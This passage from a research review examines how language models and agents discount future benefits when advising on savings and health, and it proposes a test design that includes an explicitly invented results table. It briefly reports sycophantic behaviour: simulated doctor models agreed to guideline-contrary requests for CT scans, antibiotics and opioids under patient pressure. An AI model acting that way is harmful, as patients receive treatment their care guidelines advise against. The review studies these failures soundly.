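For many people, though, the advice would be an improvement. In every age group, more than a fifth of survey respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while nearly everyone who followed the advice had more than that by age 30. Too much patience is most dangerous for users who already save well, like the respondent who asked for permission to go out more.

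### Spending after a job loss

When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2's advice cut their spending by about the same proportion. Real households also cut back after losing a job, but many of them have little savings. The simulated unemployed people in their fifties who followed the advice had average savings of $1.23 million and spent about $25,000 a year, compared with $55,000 for people of the same age who had jobs. With their unemployment benefits, they could have spent $55,000 over a full year by using less than 3 percent of their savings.

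Some reduction in spending makes sense, since a job loss also tends to lower later pay. But spending hardly fell in the life-cycle plan, because people drew on the reserve they had built for such an event. Patience doesn't easily explain the sharp cut either, since even a person with a high δ would rather spread a temporary loss over many years than take it all in one.

Missing information about savings does not fully explain why GPT-5.2 cut spending after job loss. When the researchers added the person's balances to the prompt and asked for dollar amounts, the response was nearly identical, though spending fell less and recovered faster. An agent with access to a user's accounts could therefore still fail to use a large reserve.

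### What the user happens to mention

The program assigned prompts at random among respondents in similar circumstances, so the researchers could estimate how the subjects in a prompt affected the advice. They adjusted for the simulated person's age, income and wealth.

When a prompt mentioned financial hardship, GPT-5.2 recommended saving about 10 percentage points less of take-home pay. For someone who takes home $60,000 a year, that is $6,000 less in savings each year. When a prompt mentioned the wider economy, such as inflation or a recession, the recommended saving rate was about 4 points higher and the recommended share in stocks about 2 points lower. Mentioning attitudes to risk raised the recommended saving rate by only 0.4 points, but also lowered the recommended share in stocks by about 2 points.

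The hardship shift seems mostly justified. Two people with the same income and savings may have very different rent, medical bills or dependents, so someone who writes that they live paycheck to paycheck has probably revealed something about these costs. But the researchers identified hardship by keywords, which included "worried about money" as well as "paycheck to paycheck." The estimate therefore combines the effects of being short of money and being worried about it, and only being short of money is a clear reason to save less.

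Keyword matching can also misclassify a prompt. The respondent who wanted to go out more wrote that they "actually struggle to justify spending." Because "struggle" is on the hardship list, the analysis would count this careful saver as a person in hardship.

The shift toward saving when users mention the economy is harder to justify. A recession makes job loss more likely, so a larger reserve is sensible, but that is also true for users who don't mention the recession. Two people in the same occupation who face the same risk should not get different savings plans because one of them has been reading the news. The shift is better justified when the user adds a personal fact, such as working for a builder who has few new orders. The keyword list also included interest rates, and a fall in rates does not clearly call for more saving. It reduces the return on saving, but it also means that a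 person needs to save more to reach the same goal.

These estimates describe whole prompts that contained certain words. The researchers did not add or remove a mention of hardship while keeping the rest of the prompt the same, so other differences between the prompts may explain part of the effect.

The advice a user receives also varies by chance. When the researchers ran the same prompt through the full procedure five times, recommended yearly spending typically had a standard deviation of $3,220. For someone who takes home $60,000, that is about 5 percent of income, slightly more than the effect of mentioning the economy.

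### Who wrote the prompt

The researchers repeated the simulation with prompts from one group of respondents at a time, keeping the random changes in pay, jobs and returns the same. The differences in wealth at age 60 came from how people wrote their prompts and how GPT-5.2 answered them.

| Whose prompts | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 lower | Less saving |
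| Women, compared with men | $60,000 lower | Less money in stocks |
| People who missed a question on a financial literacy test, compared with those who missed none | $46,000 lower | Less money in stocks |

Only the gap between people with and without AI experience comes mainly from the choice between spending now and later. Experienced users were more likely to frame their request as a professional task. One told the model to act as a qualified financial analyst and described an existing retirement account. A respondent without AI experience asked for a budget for a $20-an-hour job. GPT-5.2 may have inferred different goals from these prompts, which would justify some of the gap. But if the two users have the same needs and one just knows how to prompt a chatbot, the model should not advise them differently.

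To separate what people write from how GPT-5.2 treats them, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. The "I am a woman" label lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by about half a percentage point in a single year. Its estimated effect on the saving rate was a reduction of 1.8 points (standard error 1.6), which is consistent with no effect but also with a reduction of up to about five points, so the experiment does not show that the advice on saving was neutral. Labels for race had no detectable effect on saving or the share in stocks.

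### When the model moves the money

All of these results are based on the assumption that people do what GPT-5.2 recommends. Real users can ignore advice, forget it or follow only part of it. An agent with access to a bank account can act without relying on the user to follow its advice. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) argue in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* that such agents already make consumption decisions for users often enough to need their own field of study.

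A recommendation can be reasonable as advice but wrong as an action. If a saving target is set high because people tend to fall short of it, an agent that transfers the full amount will save too much, and the user may not notice until a bill arrives. An agent can also repeat a mistake every month without asking again. But it can keep a record of earlier decisions and check real balances, which GPT-5.2 could not do in the simulation. A separate question is whether the agent should follow the user's own patience or a planner's.

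There is less evidence about how models spend and save when they make the choices themselves. A 2025 review, *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, describes model agents in economic simulations as favoring immediate rewards more than people do. Several experiments have since found models spending too little.

In *A Multi-LLM-Agent-Based Framework for Economic and Public Policy Analysis*, Hao and Xie (2025) gave five models from 2024 a savings problem with a known answer. Each model played a middle-aged worker in urban China with two periods of equal length ahead, work and retirement. The prompt stated the worker's savings, the income in each period, the interest rate, a formula for the benefit of spending, and a discount factor (δ) equivalent to 0.99 a year. The best plan was to spend about 726,000 units while working and 800,000 in retirement.

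DeepSeek-V3 came within 5 percent of the best plan 91 percent of the time, GPT-4o 56 percent and Llama 3.1 405B 4 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama often left money unspent in both periods. When Hao and Xie removed the formula and asked the models to follow their gut feeling, most left more unspent.

Patience cannot explain money left over after the last period. A higher δ moves spending from work to retirement, but leftover money could benefit only the worker's heirs, whom the models seldom mentioned. The models either made arithmetic errors or treated saving as good in itself. An estimate based only on spending during the working years would count both as patience. These models are old, and newer ones would probably do better on the arithmetic.

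*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) used a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, to run 100 agents in a simulation of a lakeside district in Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses. After one simulated day, 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 rupees. Thirteen days later, the gap between their wealth and that of the other agents was still 96.7 percent of the grant. By the paper's two measures, the recipients had spent 3 to 4 percent of the money, compared with a cited 20 to 50 percent for human households.

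The experiment had a good comparison group, since both sets of agents lived in the same town at the same time. But it does not show that the agents were saving for something. Two weeks is a short time to spend a windfall, and food seems to have been the main thing they could buy. An agent that has no use for more food will keep its money whatever its δ. In economic theory, a person with enough savings would also spread a small windfall over many years, so spending little of it in two weeks isn't necessarily a mistake.

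Replacing Qwen with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured, while removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect. A bank that switches its savings agent to a new model should therefore retest how the agent spends and saves, even if the instructions and the user's records stay the same.

*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) notes that simulated populations, like digital twins, vary less than real people. In *Do LLM Agents Really Mimic Humans?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared model agents with a large survey of American consumers and also found that the agents varied less. The agents responded weakly to economic trends as well.

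Training on real household data may not remove the bias toward low spending. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *S2-MAS*, trained models on recorded answers about income, spending, debt and savings, then used one to predict the yearly spending of 1,060 households. Its errors were about 3 percent smaller than those of a program that assumed perfectly rational households, but its average prediction was 19.7 percent below what the households had spent. If a household spends $50,000 a year, an agent relying on such a forecast would expect it to need only about $40,000. The agent could then put the other $10,000 into a retirement account, where the household could not easily withdraw it to pay its bills.

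## Choices that affect a user's health

Many health decisions involve a tradeoff between comfort now and health later. Someone who skips exercise enjoys a free evening but may have worse health decades later, while painful physiotherapy hurts before it helps. An agent makes such choices when it orders a user's food or plans their week.

### Why health is harder to score than money

A researcher can check a savings decision against a market interest rate, but health has no such rate because nobody can lend a healthy year and get it back with interest. *Discounting health and money* notes that health is less tradeable across time than money, and that inflation and economic growth are weaker reasons to discount health than to discount money. The body that guides British health policy still discounts costs and health benefits at the same 3.5 percent a year. At that rate, a benefit 30 years away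 counts 36 percent as much as the same benefit today.

People often discount money and health at different rates. *Discounting money and health effects from communicable and noncommunicable diseases in Thailand* found annual discount rates of 6.2 percent for money and 1.3 percent for health. At these rates, a ten-year delay reduces the value people place on money by 45 percent and on health by 12 percent. But the gap is not universal, as the paper also cites a study that found rates of 27.8 percent for money and 29.4 percent for health.

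The same person can also be patient about money and impatient about health, or the reverse. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes experiments in which discount rates for health and money correlated only weakly. Some people even show negative time preference for health, possibly because they want to get an illness over with. If models resemble people in this respect, a low k on the Kirby questionnaire, which measures discounting of money, is weak evidence of how an agent would plan meals.

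Rasmussen, Camp and Lawyer (2024), in *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, conclude that people discount food, drink, drugs and sex more steeply than money. A choice between cake and a healthy heart therefore combines something people discount steeply with something they may hardly discount at all.

People also disagree about what counts as a good result. In *Living longer or living better*, a study of head and neck cancer survivors, 53 percent favored quality of life, 22 percent favored a longer life and 25 percent weighed the two equally. A score that counts only years of life would not reflect what most of them wanted.

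### Grocery shopping after traumatic text

*Inducing State Anxiety in LLM Agents Reproduces Human-Like Biases in Consumer Decision-Making* (Ben-Zion, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) tests whether distressing text changes what an agent buys. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shopped for groceries with a budget of $24, $54 or $108, before and after reading traumatic stories. Across 2,250 runs, the stories lowered the basket's nutritional quality score by 0.081 to 0.126, depending on the model and budget.

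The standardized effects (the fall divided by the usual spread between baskets) ranged from 1.07 to 2.05. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread before and after the stories, a random basket bought after them would be less healthy than a random one bought before them 78 to 93 percent of the time.

A consistent shift in diet can still be small, because even a modest change produces a large standardized effect when an agent buys nearly the same basket every time. If the smallest fall goes with the smallest standardized effect and the largest with the largest, the typical spread between baskets was only 0.06 to 0.08.

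The fall in the score could represent a small or large change in food, depending on how the score rates and weights each product. For example, if products are rated from 0 to 1 and the basket's score is their average, weighted by spending, a fall of 0.1 for a $54 basket would mean moving $5.40 from the best-rated food to the worst, or $10.80 from food rated 0.8 to food rated 0.3. One such basket would do little harm, but an agent that kept the stories in its memory might buy a similar one every week.

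The score fell at all three budgets, so a shortage of money for healthy food is an unlikely cause.

### Explanations other than impatience

The shopping task did not offer rewards at different dates, and the agent does not eat what it buys, so the result may not be present bias, although it looks as if distress made immediate pleasure more attractive. There are at least three other explanations. The agent may have played the part of a distressed shopper. It may have learned to associate distress with comfort food, without adopting a role. Or any long, irrelevant text may have disturbed its choices.

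The table shows what each explanation predicts for the basket's health score under three control conditions.

| Control condition | Present bias | Role-play | Association | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text of the same length | No fall | No fall | No fall | Fall |
| Traumatic text, then shopping for a calm stranger | Fall | No fall | Fall | Fall |
| Traumatic text, with delivery in a week | Smaller fall | Fall or smaller fall | Fall | Fall |

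The last condition is based partly on the snack experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which people chose healthier food for the following week than for the same day. Role-play could also produce a smaller fall in this condition if the agent imitates a shopper with present bias.

The reported fall is the difference between baskets from before and after the traumatic stories. That comparison uses none of these three controls, so it is consistent with all four explanations. If both shopping trips took place in one conversation, the second basket might also differ just because it came second. A repeat trip with no story in between would test this.

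Research on simulated patients makes role-play and association more plausible as explanations. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026), six models played patients from five published cases and completed a questionnaire that scores severity from 0 to 6. On average, the models overstated severity by 0.7 to 1.8 points. The patient with the mildest case had scored 2.64, but the models playing that patient scored between 4.08 and 5.37. The models gave nearly the same answers whether they received a full life history or only a diagnosis and a few basic facts, which suggests that they relied on a stereotype.

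Haase and colleagues also ran two controls that a grocery experiment could copy. Models that played a healthy person scored near zero, so the high scores came from the patient role rather than a general tendency to report eating problems. With no role, scores differed between models across almost the whole scale, so a grocery experiment needs a separate baseline for each model.

A basket with a lower nutrition score is not always a worse choice. If the traumatic story is the user's own, a shift toward ready meals may be warranted because the user may not feel able to cook. Conversely, a basket of low-calorie food might score well but harm a user with anorexia.

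### Years of life against income

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) measured how much income GPT-5.4 would trade for a longer life. They wrote 28 life stories of three to five paragraphs, each covering a person's work, family, income and death. They randomly varied the age at death from 60 to 90 and annual household income by up to a third in either direction. Some stories also mentioned hardship at work or good health.

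About 2,900 Americans read pairs of these stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 made the same 29,748 choices in the role of an adult American, either answering immediately or reasoning first. The human results were unpublished at the time, so the model could not have memorized them.

Two people who read the same pair agreed 61 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person about 66 percent of the time when it answered directly and 68 percent when it reasoned. Part of its advantage comes from consistency, since people often changed their own answers when they saw a pair again.

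The researchers estimated how strongly each feature affected the choices, then divided the effect of longevity by the effect of income to measure how much longevity was valued relative to income. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, longevity affected its choices 1.84 times as much as it affected people's, and income 1.27 times as much. Relative to income, the model therefore valued longevity about 44 percent more than people did. The table gives the same comparison for all the models tested.

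| Model | Reasons first? | Value of longevity relative to income, compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 126% higher |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 44% higher |
| o3 | Yes | 42% higher |
| o4-mini | Yes | 21% higher |
| GPT-4o | No | 5% lower |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 31% lower |
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 51% lower |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 72% lower |

The four middle estimates range from 44 percent above the human value to 5 percent below it and are uncertain enough that they could be equal to it, while the others clearly differ from it. If a typical person would give up 10 percent of income for a given gain in lifespan, the estimates imply that GPT-5.4 would give up about 14 percent when answering directly and 21 percent when reasoning. An agent that valued lifespan as GPT-5.4 does when reasoning might push users to sacrifice more for a long life than they would choose to.

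The study does not measure discounting, because caring more about extra years at the end of life could reflect either patience or valuing life more than money. It also cannot test for present bias, because each story describes a completed life and no option offers an immediate benefit. The results are more informative about longevity than about health, because people's responses to the good-health sentence were too noisy for a useful comparison.

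Extra information about each person barely helped GPT-5.4 predict that person's choices. The researchers gave it each respondent's demographics and answers to eight questions, including how important a long life was to them and how willing they were to give something up for a later benefit. The correlation between its predictions and people's choices rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when it answered directly and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned before answering.

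### Agents that plan care or give advice

Few studies have directly tested whether a health agent favors a user's comfort now over a larger benefit later. The closest evidence comes from simulated emergency visits in *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where 19 models each played a doctor while a simulated patient pressed for treatment that the model's guidelines advised against. On average, the models agreed to 44 percent of requests for a CT scan for a headache, 38 percent of those for antibiotics and 27 percent of those for opioids.

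Peng and colleagues suggest that the models gave more weight to immediate harms, such as an overdose, than to delayed ones, such as the effects of radiation. GPT-5's choices fit this explanation, since it never agreed to opioids or antibiotics but ordered the scan in 52 percent of visits. GPT-5 Mini, however, agreed to opioids slightly more often than to scans. Opioids also differ from scans in ways other than timing, as they are more notorious and their harms can be more severe. Researchers could isolate the effect of timing by changing only when the prompt says the harm would occur.

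*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) had seven models act as primary-care doctors and rate which preventive services to discuss with two patients. It scored priorities in years of life gained. The models' rankings closely matched those of real doctors. But in short visits, 38 percent of real doctors prioritized counseling on diet, exercise and weight, compared with 9 percent of the simulated doctors.

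Impatience does not explain this gap well, because the benefits of screening and other preventive services also come later. The models may have exaggerated a habit they learned from medical practice. Several gained more years per chosen service than the doctors did, partly by choosing fewer services. That measure can mislead. Choosing one service worth three years scores 3, but adding a second worth one year lowers the score to 2, even though the total rises to four years.

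*Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that forecasts how changes in steps, sleep and exercise would affect a user over 12 weeks. The system summarizes the benefit as a lower "health age" and explicitly weighs it against the effort required, within safety limits. A language model then writes the plan. In blind comparisons, lifestyle coaches preferred these plans to ones based only on past data 71 percent of the time, and expected people to follow them better. Nobody has yet tried the plans on users.

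In this design, the weight on effort plays much of the role that patience would play in a person. Raising it produces an easier plan with a smaller benefit, even if the forecasts stay the same. Developers can inspect and change this weight more easily than a preference hidden inside a language model.

Trials with real users measure the effects of an agent's advice rather than its choices. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that gave 81 people a diet chatbot for seven weeks in 2024. Some had a version that used Llama 3 8B to reword messages and offer support with problems such as stress eating. Only one of 18 comparisons between groups on dietary goals was statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. The model was small and is now old, so a newer one might do better.

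*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a British trial with 2,302 participants, in which 73 percent of those who discussed health with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks later, participants who had received personal advice had no higher well-being than those who had chatted about hobbies, but most benefits of better diet or exercise take longer to appear.

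How users feel during a conversation is a poor guide to its long-term effects on them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that an AI steered to seek a relationship with users improved their mood in the moment but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health over a month. *Position* (2026), a paper on designing language models for well-being, argues that most current uses favor immediate benefits and that companies' revenue and retention targets reinforce this.

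Longer tests may not measure the trade-off either. *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (2026) simulated 90 days of conversations for each of 20 patients. It scored agents on memory, accuracy, outdated information, responses to dangerous readings, privacy and how well they met the user's needs. An agent could score well on most of these and still recommend the more comfortable option every day.

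## Whose time preference an agent should follow, and how to test it

A developer who can make an agent more or less patient still has to decide whose patience it should have. Suppose a user puts $1,000 in a workplace savings plan that will pay out $1,200 if the money stays there until the end of December. The user can withdraw the $1,000 earlier but would lose the extra $200. In January, they tell an agent to leave the money in the plan even if they later ask for it. At the end of June, after a breakup, they write that they feel awful and want the $1,000 today. They have enough money for their bills.

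Present bias can explain the change. If β is 0.7 and δ is close to 1, the user values the two payments at $700 and $840 in January, when both are in the future, and prefers to wait. In June, the $1,000 is available immediately, so it counts in full, while the $1,200 is still worth only $840.

### The wish, the plan and the outside standard

The agent could follow the user's current wish and withdraw the money. The money belongs to the user, who knows things about their life that the agent does not. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that preferences change with age, circumstances and experience, so a plan can become outdated even if it was right at the start. The strongest objection is that the user may change their mind by the end of the evening. An agent that follows the current wish gives the user no protection against the problem the rule was meant to solve.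 The wish also depends partly on the agent, because asking people what they want helps to form their preferences. For example, the user may answer "Do you want your $1,000?" differently from "Do you want to give up $200?"

If the agent follows the user's settled plan instead, it leaves the money alone. The user made this plan in January, when neither payment was immediate, so present bias could not favor either one, and the user foresaw a request like the one in June. But it is not obvious why the user's preference in January should take priority over their preference in June. The user also made the plan without knowing about later events, such as a job loss.

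An outside standard, such as the market interest rate or medical advice, does not depend on the user's mood or on the date. Waiting six months for an extra 20 percent is equivalent to a return of 44 percent a year. A user who needed cash in June could borrow $1,000 at 20 percent a year, repay about $1,095 in December and still be $105 better off than if they had withdrawn the money. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that correcting inconsistent time preferences may be a proper role for an adviser with a duty to act in the client's interest. But an interest rate only shows which option is worth more money. An agent that relied on it alone would advise someone who cannot get a loan to wait until December, even if they wanted the $1,000 to visit a dying parent in July.

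If the user set up a rule to resist temptation, following that plan seems the best default. A relevant new fact or a lasting change of mind should override it. The agent could check whether the change will last by offering to make the withdrawal in a week. With a β of 0.7, the user values $1,000 next week at $700 and would turn the offer down, so accepting it would suggest a reason other than present bias.

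This check is less reliable if the user discounts hyperbolically. Someone with a k of 0.00125 per day would also set the rule in January and want to break it in June, but they would still choose the $1,000 after a week's delay, because they would value it at $991 and the $1,200 at $980. They would prefer to wait for the $1,200 only if the agent delayed the $1,000 by at least 17 days.

### Inferring a plan from inconsistent choices

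Many users never state a plan, so an agent might try to infer one from their past choices. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, or working backward from behavior to the goals that would explain it. Most such methods treat choices that don't fit the inferred goals as random errors, so a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit would appear to want to smoke.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for temptation when inferring preferences from choices. In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and stops there instead. She is "naive", meaning she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth is "sophisticated" and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. When a simulated diner chose donuts twice and the cafe once, the method gave a 59 percent probability that the diner preferred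 the cafe. A version without temptation inferred that the diner preferred donuts. In an experiment with 120 people who had already seen the diner choose the cafe, participants also considered temptation the most plausible explanation for routes like Alice's and Beth's.

The method assumes that a person's real preference is the option with the greater total benefit before discounting, which favors the plan over the wish from the start. A 59 percent probability would also be weak grounds for refusing a user access to their own money.

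Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show why more data may not help. In their example, joining a gym costs 1, exercising costs 16 and the later benefit is worth 30. The person divides an outcome by 1 plus the number of steps until it arrives. Before joining, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

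so the person joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such a change. With any other kind, it is unclear whether the "best" course of action includes the exercise.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, in general, even unlimited observations of such a person do not reveal enough about their goals to identify the best course of action. Evans and colleagues reach an answer because they add assumptions about which goals and biases are likely. If an agent can talk to the user, it is simpler to ask about the plan before temptation arises.

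### Commitment devices and task graphs

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) explains why commitment devices, such as a locked account or an early deadline, can help. It represents a project as a graph whose points are stages of progress and whose links are tasks that each take some effort. At each stage, the person counts the effort of the next task in full and multiplies the effort of all later tasks by β. They take the first step on the route with the lowest total, then compare the routes again.

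In one example, β is 0.5 and there are three routes to the goal.

| Route | Actual cost | Cost as it looks from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Through a and b | 16 + 2 + 2 = 20 | 18 |
| Through c and d | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 16 |
| Through c and e | 8 + 2 + 16 = 26 | 17 |

The person goes to c, intending to continue through d. From c, however, the route through d seems to cost 12 and the route through e seems to cost 10, so the person switches to e, for a total cost of 26, the highest of any route. Removing the link from c to e would reduce the total to 24, and removing the link from the start to c would reduce it to 20. Someone whose preferences never changed could not benefit from losing an option in this way.

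The model assumes that the person is naive, that δ is 1 and that costs never change. Under these assumptions, locking an account cannot trap a user in an emergency, which is the main danger in practice.

*Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) adds a manager who changes the graph to guide the person. Bob, an engineer with a β of 0.5, will earn a reward of 36 for finishing a product, but the reward feels like 18 while he works. He plans to take a shortcut that skips a safety evaluation and has a total cost of 22. If his manager Alice only blocks the shortcut, he takes another route that also skips the evaluation. If she also adds a low-cost link from that route to the evaluation, he starts on the route, finds the new link attractive when he reaches it, and completes the evaluation at a total cost of 31.

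Bob would have refused this path at the start, when its perceived cost was 20.5, more than the reward. Alice succeeds because he cannot predict his own later choices. A savings agent could use the same technique to help a user keep to a plan, but a company could use it to get the user to do something they would have rejected if they had seen all the steps in advance. The method assumes that the manager knows the person's β, costs and reward. Even with this information, finding the smallest set of changes is computationally hard, including for graphs with a very simple structure.

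### A test with fixed amounts and dates

A test of an agent's time preference can keep the amounts and dates fixed and change only the context. In the basic prompt, the agent chooses for a user between $1,000 today and $1,200 in 180 days. The prompt states that the user has no debt and enough savings for three months, so the agent should wait. The agent should still wait when the tester reverses the order of the options, adds upset remarks or assigns a cheerful role. It should take the $1,000 when waiting would leave the user unable to pay the rent, when the user could pay off an expensive debt or when the later payment would arrive after a deadline.

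The developer has to choose a standard before scoring the answers. A user's upset remarks are irrelevant if they only express a mood. If they include a request to withdraw the money, the agent should comply when the standard is the user's current wish, but not when it is the settled plan.

The table shows invented results for 200 runs of each prompt, half with each order of the options.

| Prompt | Correct choice | Waited, $1,000 listed first | Waited, $1,200 listed first | Waited overall |
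|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Wait | 88% | 92% | 90% |
| User is upset | Wait | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Cheerful role | Wait | 87% | 89% | 88% |
| Rent due Friday, no other money | Take $1,000 | 22% | 18% | 20% |
| $1,000 debt at 60% a year | Take $1,000 | 58% | 62% | 60% |
| User needs the money within 90 days | Take $1,000 | 2% | 4% | 3% |

The upset remarks lowered the share that waited by 15 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 8 to 22), so the agent fails this part of the test. Nearly all of the shift occurred when the $1,000 came first, so a tester who used only the other order would have missed it.

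The cheerful role produced a 2-point fall, but the interval runs from a 4-point rise to an 8-point fall, so the role could still have an important effect. If the developer can accept a fall of up to 5 points, confirming that the true fall is smaller than that would take about 840 runs of each prompt, assuming the observed fall stayed at 2 points.

The agent handled the deadline well but not the debt. Over 180 days, the debt would cost about $261 in interest, more than the $200 gained by waiting. The agent waited 60 percent of the time, down from 90 percent, so it still made the wrong choice in most runs. A score should therefore include how often the agent is right and whether its choices move in the right direction.

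Occasional lapses also add up. If an agent made the basic choice independently each month and waited 90 percent of the time, it would have only a 28 percent chance of keeping to the plan for a whole year.

The test also needs an offer where waiting is wrong from the start, so that an agent that always waits will fail. If the later payment is only $1,010 and the user's savings account pays 5 percent a year, the agent should take the $1,000, which would grow to about $1,024 by then.

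Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, varied many relevant facts at once to test whether models respond to them. They asked GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 to choose investments for 1,000 invented clients whose age, income, savings, time horizon and other details varied almost independently. They then trained simple statistical models to predict the advice from these details. For most of the language models, the client's stated tolerance for risk accounted for 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight, and income had little influence. The largest model, GPT-5.4, used the facts more evenly.

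This method does not require a correct answer for each client, so it suits decisions on which good advisers disagree. But it can't show whether an agent responds too much or too little to a fact. The fixed offer can show this, because a tester can calculate when waiting stops being worthwhile.

### Defaults and suggestions

Agents often choose on a website or in an app, where one option may be preselected or recommended. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026, *PNAS*) tested how much this affects agents' choices. Fourteen models played a game in which they chose between baskets of prizes. The prizes' values were hidden, but the models could spend points to reveal them before choosing. The researchers compared the models with people who had played the same game.

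When the game offered one basket as a default, the share of people who chose it rose from 51 to 88 percent. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted it every time. Accepting was often sensible, because the researchers had picked the default with a simple rule that tended to find good baskets. Almost all the models therefore earned about as many points as people did, and their scores did not show that some were accepting the default automatically.

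Suggestions are a better test because the game picked the suggested basket at random. A suggestion was worth the same whether it came before or after a player's first choice. People accepted 35 percent of early suggestions and 25 percent of late ones. Many models accepted 42 to 77 percent of late suggestions. The model o3 Mini accepted only 7 percent of them, although it accepted early suggestions more often than people did.

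The strongest reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people in their responses to defaults or suggestions. GPT-5's response to defaults depended on how much it reasoned. With minimal reasoning, it accepted the default 99 percent of the time, and with medium reasoning, it did so less often than people. Low reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal reasoning, and medium reasoning cost more than 100 times as much. Asking models to think step by step or showing them examples of human play did not remove the problem.

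The game did not involve delayed rewards, so it does not show that a default makes an agent less patient. But the same agent might well choose "Withdraw now" if a savings app had preselected it. Similar effects appear on more realistic pages. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran 17 models through more than 80,000 trials on a simulated shopping site. They found that price, ratings, order and labels such as "best seller" swayed agents far more than they swayed people. In some trials, they gave both products the same price and rating, so a label was one of the few reasons left to prefer either.

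A test of a savings agent could do the same by showing the $1,000 and $1,200 offers on a realistic page and changing which one is preselected or recommended. Businesses may begin to choose such features deliberately, since they have a reason to influence agents. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh developed a way to measure such influence and applied it to more than six million Etsy listings.

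### Comparing the remedies

The most direct evidence is for stating a deadline. In the investment experiment with 30 models, the best ones nearly always chose money that would arrive in time, although most small open models did not. Stating a discount factor, δ, is less dependable. When the prompt for the two-period savings problem gave δ, some models came close to the best plan much more often than others. Few users know their own δ, but an instruction such as "leave it until December unless I lose my job" is easy to write and check. General instructions to decide rationally have had small effects. Activation steering needs careful adjustment and access to the model's internal activity.

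GPT-5.2's savings advice was less extreme with the structured prompt than with people's own prompts. But Choukhmane and colleagues found that, with either kind of prompt, the share of savings in stocks drifted up and down with the market almost one for one. The model tended to advise people on where to put new savings, but not on rebalancing what they already had. Supplying a person's balances and asking for dollar amounts, without the rest of the structured prompt, lowered the proportion of withdrawals at or below 4 percent of savings only from 98 to 92 percent, so most of the improvement probably came from the prompt's other contents.

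Moving the calculation outside the model is the best remedy for arithmetic errors. In *CIFQA*, Parekh, Tiwari and Saxena (2026) used a language model to interpret questions about fixed-term bank deposits and plan the calculation, while ordinary software looked up the rates and did the arithmetic. The system answered 95.5 percent of the calculation-heavy questions correctly. It outperformed GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the formulas and rates but answered directly. The test had only 126 questions, all about the product the software was built for. An agent that writes and runs its own code might do just as well.

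Software can also make an agent more consistent. When Choukhmane and colleagues repeatedly converted one fixed piece of advice into dollar amounts, recommended yearly spending typically had a standard deviation of $335. That was about a tenth of the standard deviation when GPT-5.2 wrote new advice each time. An agent would avoid most of this variation by recording the user's rule once and letting software apply it every month.

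A calculator can show the June user that withdrawing costs $200, but not whether the money is worth more to them now. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) describes agents that discuss goals and limits with the user, pass them to a program that finds the best solution, and then explain the result. The conversation helps users discover what they want, though it may also influence them.

Asking users to confirm an irreversible step is sensible, but evidence from software agents shows that this safeguard easily fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the request for approval did not make the consequences clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of trust, and suggests stronger warnings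 for actions that are hard to undo.

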